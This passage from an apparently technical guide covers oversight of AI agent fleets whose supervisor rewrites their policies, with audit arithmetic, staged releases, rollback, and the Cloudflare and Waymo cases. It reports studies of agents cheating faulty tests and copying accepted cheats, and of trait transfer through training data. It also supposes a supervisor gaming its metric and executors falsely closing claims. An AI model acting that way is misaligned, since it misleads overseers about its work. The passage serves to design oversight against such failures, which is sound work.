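Suppose the executors have improved since the earlier examples. They now escalate 600 claims an hour, and 0.5% of their kept decisions are wrong. After the supervisor rewrites their policies, escalations fall to 300 an hour. The executors may have learned to handle the 300 claims they no longer escalate, or the rewrite may have made them more confident without making them more accurate.

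| | Before the rewrite | After, if executors improved | After, if they became overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalations an hour | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Error rate among kept decisions | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Wrong kept decisions an hour | about 300 | about 300 | about 900 |
| Cost of those errors an hour | $6,000 | $6,000 | $18,000 |
| Errors expected in an audit of 2,000 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

Both cases produce the same escalation log and save the same $120 an hour on reviews. An audit of 2,000 decisions the executors kept can distinguish the two cases, because it would usually find 4 to 17 errors in the good case and 20 to 41 in the bad one. The audit's reviews cost $800, plus the time of the employee who settles the supervisor's objections.

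The audit has to cover all the claims that executors keep, not only the kinds they have stopped escalating. In the bad case there are about 600 extra errors an hour but only 300 extra kept claims, so at least half of the new errors must be on claims the executors were already keeping.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues produced both outcomes. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered school mathematics problems and escalated to Gemini 2.0 Flash when its confidence fell below a fixed threshold. Each time Gemini answered, it also wrote a general strategy for similar problems. The system then added two stored strategies to each new problem GPT-3.5 received, either the two most relevant or two chosen at random.

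| | Escalation rate | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| No strategies | 59.4% | 66.0% |
| Relevant strategies | 30.8% | 70.4% |
| Random strategies | 54.2% | 63.6% |

Both kinds of strategy reduced escalations, but the random ones also reduced accuracy. The paper's figures imply that GPT-3.5 was right on about 26% of the answers it kept without strategies, 29% with random ones and 60% with relevant ones. Random strategies therefore reduced accuracy by leading GPT-3.5 to keep more answers when Gemini would have done much better, even though the kept answers were no worse on average. A steady error rate among kept decisions is reassuring only if it is low enough to justify keeping the extra cases.

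The relevant strategies more than doubled the number of tokens that GPT-3.5 processed, but the total bill still fell by half. An operator should include the cost of longer prompts when calculating what a rewrite saves.

### What to do after a rewrite

The operator should first freeze the threshold and hold back further rewrites. If the threshold and the policy change together, nobody can tell which one changed the escalation rate. The old threshold may be wrong for the new policy, so the operator should measure the new policy before using it on real claims.

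The operator then needs to measure calibration again. The old recalibration table no longer applies, but the labelled claims behind it are still useful, because the right answer to a claim doesn't depend on which executor handles it. Running the new executors on 5,000 stored claims costs $50 at a cent each. The supervisor must not have used those claims when rewriting the policies, or the results will look too good. The operator also needs some recent claims in the set, and a new estimate of the supervisor's accuracy on the claims that executors now escalate.

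The operator can then reset the threshold with the cost rule, check that the supervisor can handle the expected number of requests, and let the executors resume. An audit of kept decisions should follow soon afterwards, because stored claims may not include what the rewrite broke. Kar and Kumar use a similar condition in their simulated grid of agents, where the choice of the next region to open depends on calibration as well as accuracy.

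This routine limits how often rewrites can happen. ThriftyDAgger retrains after every attempt, which would leave no time for an audit of 2,000 decisions. A retailer could collect a week's proposed edits, test each one separately, then install the good ones together and recalibrate once. Installing edits together makes a fault harder to trace, so the retailer should keep each edit as a separate entry that it can remove.

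### Whether the supervisor should set the threshold

The main argument for letting the supervisor set the threshold is that the best value depends on the supervisor's accuracy, the queue's length and the executors' calibration, all of which can change faster than a person can recalculate it. Nie and colleagues also offer theoretical support. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the average cost of a cascade that learns its own escalation rule approaches that of the best fixed policy.

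But their method treats the large model's answers as correct. A refund supervisor that did the same would assume its own accuracy was 100% and set the threshold at 98% instead of 95%. Executors would then escalate claims on which they were 96% likely to be right, at a cost of $1.00 each instead of 80 cents without escalation.

The supervisor's own reviews also give it one-sided evidence, because it sees the claims just below the threshold but not those just above it. It can find that the threshold is too high, if the executors would have got the claims just below it right, but not that the threshold is too low. If the operator also judges rewrites by how far escalations fall, lowering the threshold can score as well as improving the executors. The supervisor could then lower the threshold without any intent to deceive, simply by repeating whatever scored well before.

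The operator could reasonably set the cost of an error and the threshold formula, while the supervisor calculates the threshold from audit data that it neither selects nor grades. The supervisor could raise the threshold on its own, up to the limit of its review capacity, because a threshold that is too high soon raises the bill and lengthens the review queue. Lowering it should require a fresh audit, except for temporary reductions under load that follow a schedule the operator set in advance.

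## How a faulty rewrite spreads and how to limit it

If each of the retailer's 1,000 executors has an independent 1% chance of being faulty, ten are faulty on average, and the number rarely exceeds 20. If all 1,000 instead run the same rewrite, which has a 1% chance of being faulty, the average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none are faulty and a 1% chance that all of them are.

If a faulty rewrite makes ten of the retailer's executors escalate an extra tenth of their claims, they add 60 requests an hour, which the supervisor can review. A thousand executors with the same fault add 6,000 an hour, nearly seven times what it can review. More frequent rewrites also raise the risk. If the supervisor installs one rewrite a week, each with a 1% chance of a fault, the chance of at least one common-cause failure in a year is 41%. With one rewrite a day, it is 97%.

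Executors built on one model can fail together even without a rewrite. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started work on the same game at the same moment. Eighteen created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, with the same name. In another test, agents competing for a limited job queue flooded it with automated requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 out of 2.4 million. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run the same model. The refund executors have little of that variety, because they share a model and a prompt and handle the same kind of case.

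### Faults that raise confidence

In the refund example, the faulty rule about late parcels caused errors on one claim in ten and cost $120,000 in its first hour. How soon the retailer notices such a rule depends on how it affects the executors' confidence. If they become unsure about the affected claims, they escalate up to 6,000 more an hour, and the queue overflows within minutes. If the rule seems to settle those claims, the executors process them without escalating, and the supervisor never receives the claims that would expose its mistake.

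Agreement between attempts, or between executors with the same prompt, does not help detect a faulty rewrite because they all follow the same rule. An executor still running the old policy would disagree, which is one reason to keep some executors on that policy.

An audit can also miss the fault if the supervisor grades its own rewrite. If it misread the refund terms when it wrote the rule, it will probably misread them again when it checks the executors' decisions. It could then approve all 6,000 wrong decisions an hour, and the measured error rate would not change.

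The retailer also can't assume that a capable supervisor writes good rules. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. So someone other than the supervisor should grade each rewrite.

A grader from a different model family provides only limited protection, because models from different families still share many errors. Checking decisions against different evidence helps more but is slower. The retailer could have an employee compare a sample of decisions with the written refund terms, or check them against courier records and later complaints. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that judging models by the standards for human work takes more effort than most benchmarks do.

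### Executors that copy one another

Executors can also pick up a fault from each other, for example through the shared record of rulings that saves the supervisor's time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test. The instructions forbade code that simply returned the answer the faulty test expected.

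When agents worked alone, 7% cheated in this way. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, and a program labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In the refund fleet, an executor might close awkward claims by falsely recording that the customer had withdrawn them. If an automatic check accepts this, other executors that look for similar cases will find a method that passes the check.

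Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated as well. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if the cheat wasn't already labelled as accepted in the record. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% for one labelled as accepted.

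Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

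Behavior also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. About four fifths of the agents ran a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. Operators should therefore test their own executors rather than assume they will copy at these rates. The findings do suggest adding a ruling to the shared record only after an independent check, and deleting faulty rulings instead of marking them as rejected, although Vaid did not test deletion.

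*From Spark to Fire* (2026) offers a mathematical model of how errors spread between agents. Let s(t) list how likely each agent is to hold the error at step t. While the error is still rare,

s(t + 1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA)s(t),

where β is the rate at which an error crosses a link between two agents, δ is the rate at which agents correct it, A records which agents are linked, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves the list unchanged. The error grows if

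βρ(A) > δ,

where ρ(A), the largest eigenvalue of A, measures how connected the network is. If every agent has six links, ρ(A) is 6. If one hub has links to n agents that have no others, it is √n.

If errors cross each link at a rate of 2% an hour and executors correct 10% of errors an hour, the error grows by about 2% an hour when each executor has six links and dies out when each has four. When a supervisor is the hub for 1,000 executors, the number of links in this calculation is replaced by √1,000, or about 32, so the error at first grows by more than 50% an hour. In the paper's experiments, errors also saturated faster in networks with a hub than in decentralised ones.

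Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, appear to have found the opposite. They compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, all with the same tools, prompts and computing budget. Their measure of error amplification was 17.2 for agents that worked independently and whose answers were then joined together, 7.8 for agents that debated as equals, and 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator.

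The two results are compatible. The coordinator in these teams checked the other agents' work before combining it, so it could stop their errors, but a hub that does this can still spread its own errors quickly. A supervisor that both reviews claims and rewrites policies has both effects, and no other agent in the fleet checks its judgement for faults.

The figure of 17.2 estimates, from the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused. It doesn't mean that independent agents made 17 times as many mistakes. On average they failed 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for a single agent and 54% for a team with a coordinator. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification had no significant effect on success. Their teams had at most nine agents, and no agent rewrote another's policy.

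### Traits passed on through training data

When the supervisor retrains executors on text it has written, they may learn things that aren't visible in it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats while it continued sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the student sometimes became obsessed with cats too, although the training data never mentioned them. The effect appeared reliably with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also with a small Qwen model.

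Cloud and colleagues did not find this effect when the teacher and student started from different base models, so a supervisor is less likely to pass on traits to executors from another model family. The later paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Many operators use LoRA because it is cheap, so they would still be exposed even if that explanation is right. They can avoid this route by letting the supervisor edit only prompts and rules, which people can read.

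Screening the training data isn't enough either. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed that model-written data can pass safety screening and still do harm, so the retailer has to test how retrained executors behave even when their training data pass.

### The Cloudflare outage

Cloudflare carries and protects internet traffic for other companies' websites. One of its tools uses a machine-learning model to recognise bots, and a file lists which features of each request the model considers. A program regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in the network so that the tool could keep up with new kinds of bot.

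On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database (Cloudflare, 2025). The query that built the file then returned duplicate rows, and the file doubled in size. The software that read it had a limit of 200 features, far more than the 60 or so in use, but the new file exceeded that limit and the software crashed. Visitors to customers' websites began to see error pages at 11:28 UTC.

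An automated test detected the problem three minutes later, but finding the cause took more than two hours. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so it produced both good and bad versions of the file, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page also went down by coincidence, and engineers suspected an attack. They stopped the production of new files at 14:24 and had a good file in place everywhere by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

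Machines with an older version of the software failed less obviously. They kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used that score to block bots would have turned away many genuine visitors, with no error page. A refund executor that confidently follows a wrong rule fails in much the same way.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains why nothing stopped the file. New software went to the company's own employees first and then to growing shares of customers, and the system could reverse a release automatically. Configuration changes skipped these steps and reached the whole network within seconds. On 5 December, another configuration change made 28% of the applications behind the network unavailable for about 25 minutes. An operator might make the same mistake by testing a new executor model for weeks but letting the supervisor edit the shared prompt untested.

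The outage is good evidence that a shared automatic update can stop a whole fleet within minutes. It does not show how often models write faulty rewrites, because an ordinary database query produced the faulty file. The fault was also easier to notice than a wrong refund rule, since most of the affected machines stopped working.

### The Waymo school-bus recall

A Waymo software release dated 20 August 2025 introduced a fault that left the company's cars running. The software included features to stop the cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could treat itself as being in the way and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The recall report Waymo filed with NHTSA in December 2025 covers 3,067 cars, all of which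 had the defect.

Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. In October, its engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. They sent a fix to the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The features that avoided blocking buses were old, and the predictions were changed elsewhere in the software. A test of the new predictions alone might have shown an improvement. In the refund fleet, a rewrite that makes executors better at spotting angry customers could similarly change the effect of an old rule about treating them leniently. The supervisor wouldn't have edited that rule, so a review of the edited lines wouldn't find the problem.

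Waymo didn't catch the fault in the several weeks between the release date and the broad deployment. The report doesn't say what tests the company ran, but a car seldom meets a school bus with its stop arms out. Two later recalls also concern unusual situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that might drive at speed into freeway construction zones, in some cases because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

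It is also hard to tell from incidents alone whether a repair has worked. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that Austin's school district counted 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo's letter of 5 November reassuring the district about software updates. Some of the cars in those five incidents may still have been waiting for the fix. The Austin incident in January came after the update, but a remote human had wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were off.

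Waymo's recall shows how a shared fault can remain in thousands of machines for weeks when it affects only a rare situation and the machines keep working. The recall report gives no sign that a model wrote the faulty change, so the case can't show whether models would make such mistakes more or less often than engineers.

### Releasing a rewrite in stages

A *staged release* gives a rewrite to a few executors first and widens only if they do well. Suppose 0.5% of the decisions executors keep are wrong, and a rewrite raises this to 1.5%. To detect the difference, the retailer has to check decisions from executors with the new policy and from others with the old one. If e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates, the number it needs from each group is about

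n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [e₁(1 − e₁) + e₂(1 − e₂)]/(e₂ − e₁)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Here n is about 1,550. Ten executors together make 600 decisions an hour, so they take 2.6 hours to make that many. The table compares faults of different sizes, counting only the errors that the rewrite adds.

| Error rate rises from 0.5% to | Checks in each group | Time with ten executors | Extra errors in the trial | Extra errors if the whole fleet had changed |
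|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 78 | 8 minutes | 8 | 780 |
| 1.5% | 1,550 | 2.6 hours | 15 | 1,550 |
| 0.6% | 86,000 | 6 days | 86 | 8,600 |

In the middle row, the trial costs the retailer about $310 in extra errors. The same mistake across the fleet would cost $31,000 in the same time.

The trial also needs a grader. Checking 3,100 decisions in 2.6 hours means about 1,200 reviews an hour, which is more than the supervisor's five slots can handle, and the supervisor shouldn't grade its own rewrite. Another model with the same accuracy and price as the supervisor, 40 cents per review, would cost $1,240 and leave an employee about 120 objections to settle, most of them false alarms.

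The comparison is fair only if both groups get the same mix of claims, so the retailer should assign claims to them at random. Cloudflare starts with employees and free customers, which limits the harm to paying ones, but a fault that affects only large customers may not appear until later. Even with random assignment, an 80% chance of detection means that one in five rewrites with this fault would pass the trial. A second stage with 100 executors, which produces 6,000 decisions an hour, provides another chance to find it.

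The retailer can detect many faults with far fewer checks by running both policies on the same stored claims. Each claim ends in either a refund or a refusal, so when the policies disagree, exactly one is right. Suppose only the new policy is wrong on 1.2% of claims, only the old one is wrong on 0.2%, and both are wrong on 0.3%. The error rate then shows the same rise from 0.5% to 1.5%. Running 1,430 claims through both policies would cost about $29 and produce about 20 disagreements. An employee who checked those 20 would find the old policy right in about 17, which would rarely happen if the policies were equally good.

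This method suits decisions that executors make from a fixed file. A conversation or a car journey is harder to replay, because a different action at one step changes what follows. A simulator can help, but only with situations it reproduces accurately.

### What a short trial misses

A trial with ten executors is unlikely to include rare inputs. Suppose one claim in 10,000 involves a recalled product, and the rewrite gets every such claim wrong. In 2.6 hours, ten executors have only a 14% chance of receiving at least one. They would need to make 30,000 decisions, which takes 50 hours, to have a 95% chance. The whole fleet receives six such claims an hour, so if each error costs $2,000, the retailer loses $12,000 an hour.

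Extending every trial to 50 hours is a poor solution, because some cases will be too rare to appear even then. It is cheaper to keep a library of unusual claims with known answers and run each rewrite on all of them, which costs $10 for a thousand claims. Waymo's fault would be an obvious candidate for the library now, but the library can't contain cases that nobody has thought of or met yet. For those, the best protection is to limit the damage, for example by making executors stop before expensive decisions on unfamiliar claims.

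Some effects appear too slowly for a short trial to detect. A more lenient rule may look accurate for weeks, until dishonest customers discover it and send more false claims. Customers may also take a month to complain about a wrong refusal. The retailer can detect these effects only by keeping a comparison group for that long. It should assign customers, not individual claims, to the two groups so it can see how each policy changes their later behavior.

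Other effects appear only at full scale. Suppose a rewrite raises the escalation rate from 1% to 3%. With ten executors, this adds 12 requests an hour, and the supervisor's queue hardly changes. With 1,000 executors, requests rise from 600 to 1,800 an hour, twice the supervisor's capacity. Waymo's confirmation requests had a similar effect in the San Francisco blackout. Before each stage, the operator should multiply the trial's escalation rate by the size of the next group and check the result against the queue formula.

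### Rolling back and keeping the old policy

Rollback means restoring the last policy that worked. Cloudflare took nearly three hours to stop producing bad files, then only six minutes to replace the existing one. An operator can save most of this time by setting the system to reverse the latest rewrite automatically when errors rise sharply, before anyone knows the cause. If the rewrite turns out not to have caused the errors, the operator has lost a few hours of its benefit.

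The executors can also reject a rewrite that is obviously broken. Cloudflare has since changed its systems so that a machine keeps its previous file if the new one is unreadable. A refund executor could likewise reject a prompt that is far longer than usual or a rule that allows refunds above the price paid. These checks would not catch a rule that is well-formed but wrong.

Rollback changes future decisions but not past ones. To find the affected claims, the retailer has to record which version of the policy was used for each decision. It would have about 1,550 decisions to re-examine after a trial with ten executors, compared with 155,000 if the whole fleet had run the rewrite for as long.

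The operator also has to restore everything that changed along with the policy, including the threshold and the recalibration table. Rulings made under the faulty policy may remain in the shared record, where other executors can copy them. Removing those rulings and restarting the executors should help. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat and went on to a second problem in the same conversation broke the rule again. Among fresh agents that received only their predecessors' notes, the figure was 39%, not far above the 32% for agents that had started with an empty record.

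A rollback should not depend on the supervisor, because the supervisor may be the source of the fault. Cloudflare's security systems slowed its engineers by blocking some of them from the tools they needed. The company later set up backup access for 18 important services and rehearsed its use with more than 200 staff. Recovery can cause trouble too. After the good file was in place, a backlog of login attempts overloaded Cloudflare's customer dashboard for most of an hour. A refund fleet that has held thousands of claims should therefore release them gradually.

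An old policy may no longer work by the time the operator needs to return to it, for example because the refund terms have changed. Keeping some executors on the old policy shows whether it still works. If a rewrite saves $120 an hour across the fleet, leaving 100 executors on the old policy gives up $12 of that. These executors also serve as the comparison group for effects that appear slowly. If errors rise in both groups at once, the cause is more likely to be an outside event, such as a courier strike, than the rewrite.

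### What caution costs in speed

The retailer can compare the cost of staging with the loss it prevents. For the same rewrite, which saves $120 an hour, a 2.6-hour trial on ten executors gives up about $310 in savings and adds $1,240 in review costs, for a total of about $1,550. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the rewrite contains a fault as bad as the late-parcel rule, and that the retailer would need three hours to notice and reverse it across the fleet. Without the trial, the expected loss is 1% of $360,000, or $3,600. The trial is worth its cost because it would reveal such a fault within minutes.

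Adding a full day with 100 executors gives up another $2,600 in savings. That is worth paying if the rewrite affects expensive decisions or changes much of the policy, but probably not if it corrects one sentence about parcels left with a neighbour.

Delay does more harm when the rewrite repairs a fault that is already causing damage. Waymo took 12 days to send its school-bus fix to every car, and the last citation came on 14 November, nine days after the rollout began. If fraud is costing the retailer $5,000 an hour, a 2.6-hour trial costs $13,000, more than the expected loss from a fault in the rewrite. An eight-minute trial costs about $670 and would still detect a rule that spoils one claim in ten. The retailer could then install the fix everywhere except on a comparison group and do the slower checks afterwards.

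Urgency is also a common reason for skipping tests. Both of Cloudflare's outages began with changes to defences that the company wanted to keep ahead of attackers. It later concluded that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but rarely necessary. Staging doesn't have to reduce the number of changes. Cloudflare reports that one of its systems began more than 50 staged deployments in a week, often with several in progress at once. A supervisor's rewrites are harder to overlap because two edits to the same prompt can affect each other, and the retailer would then struggle to tell which one to remove.
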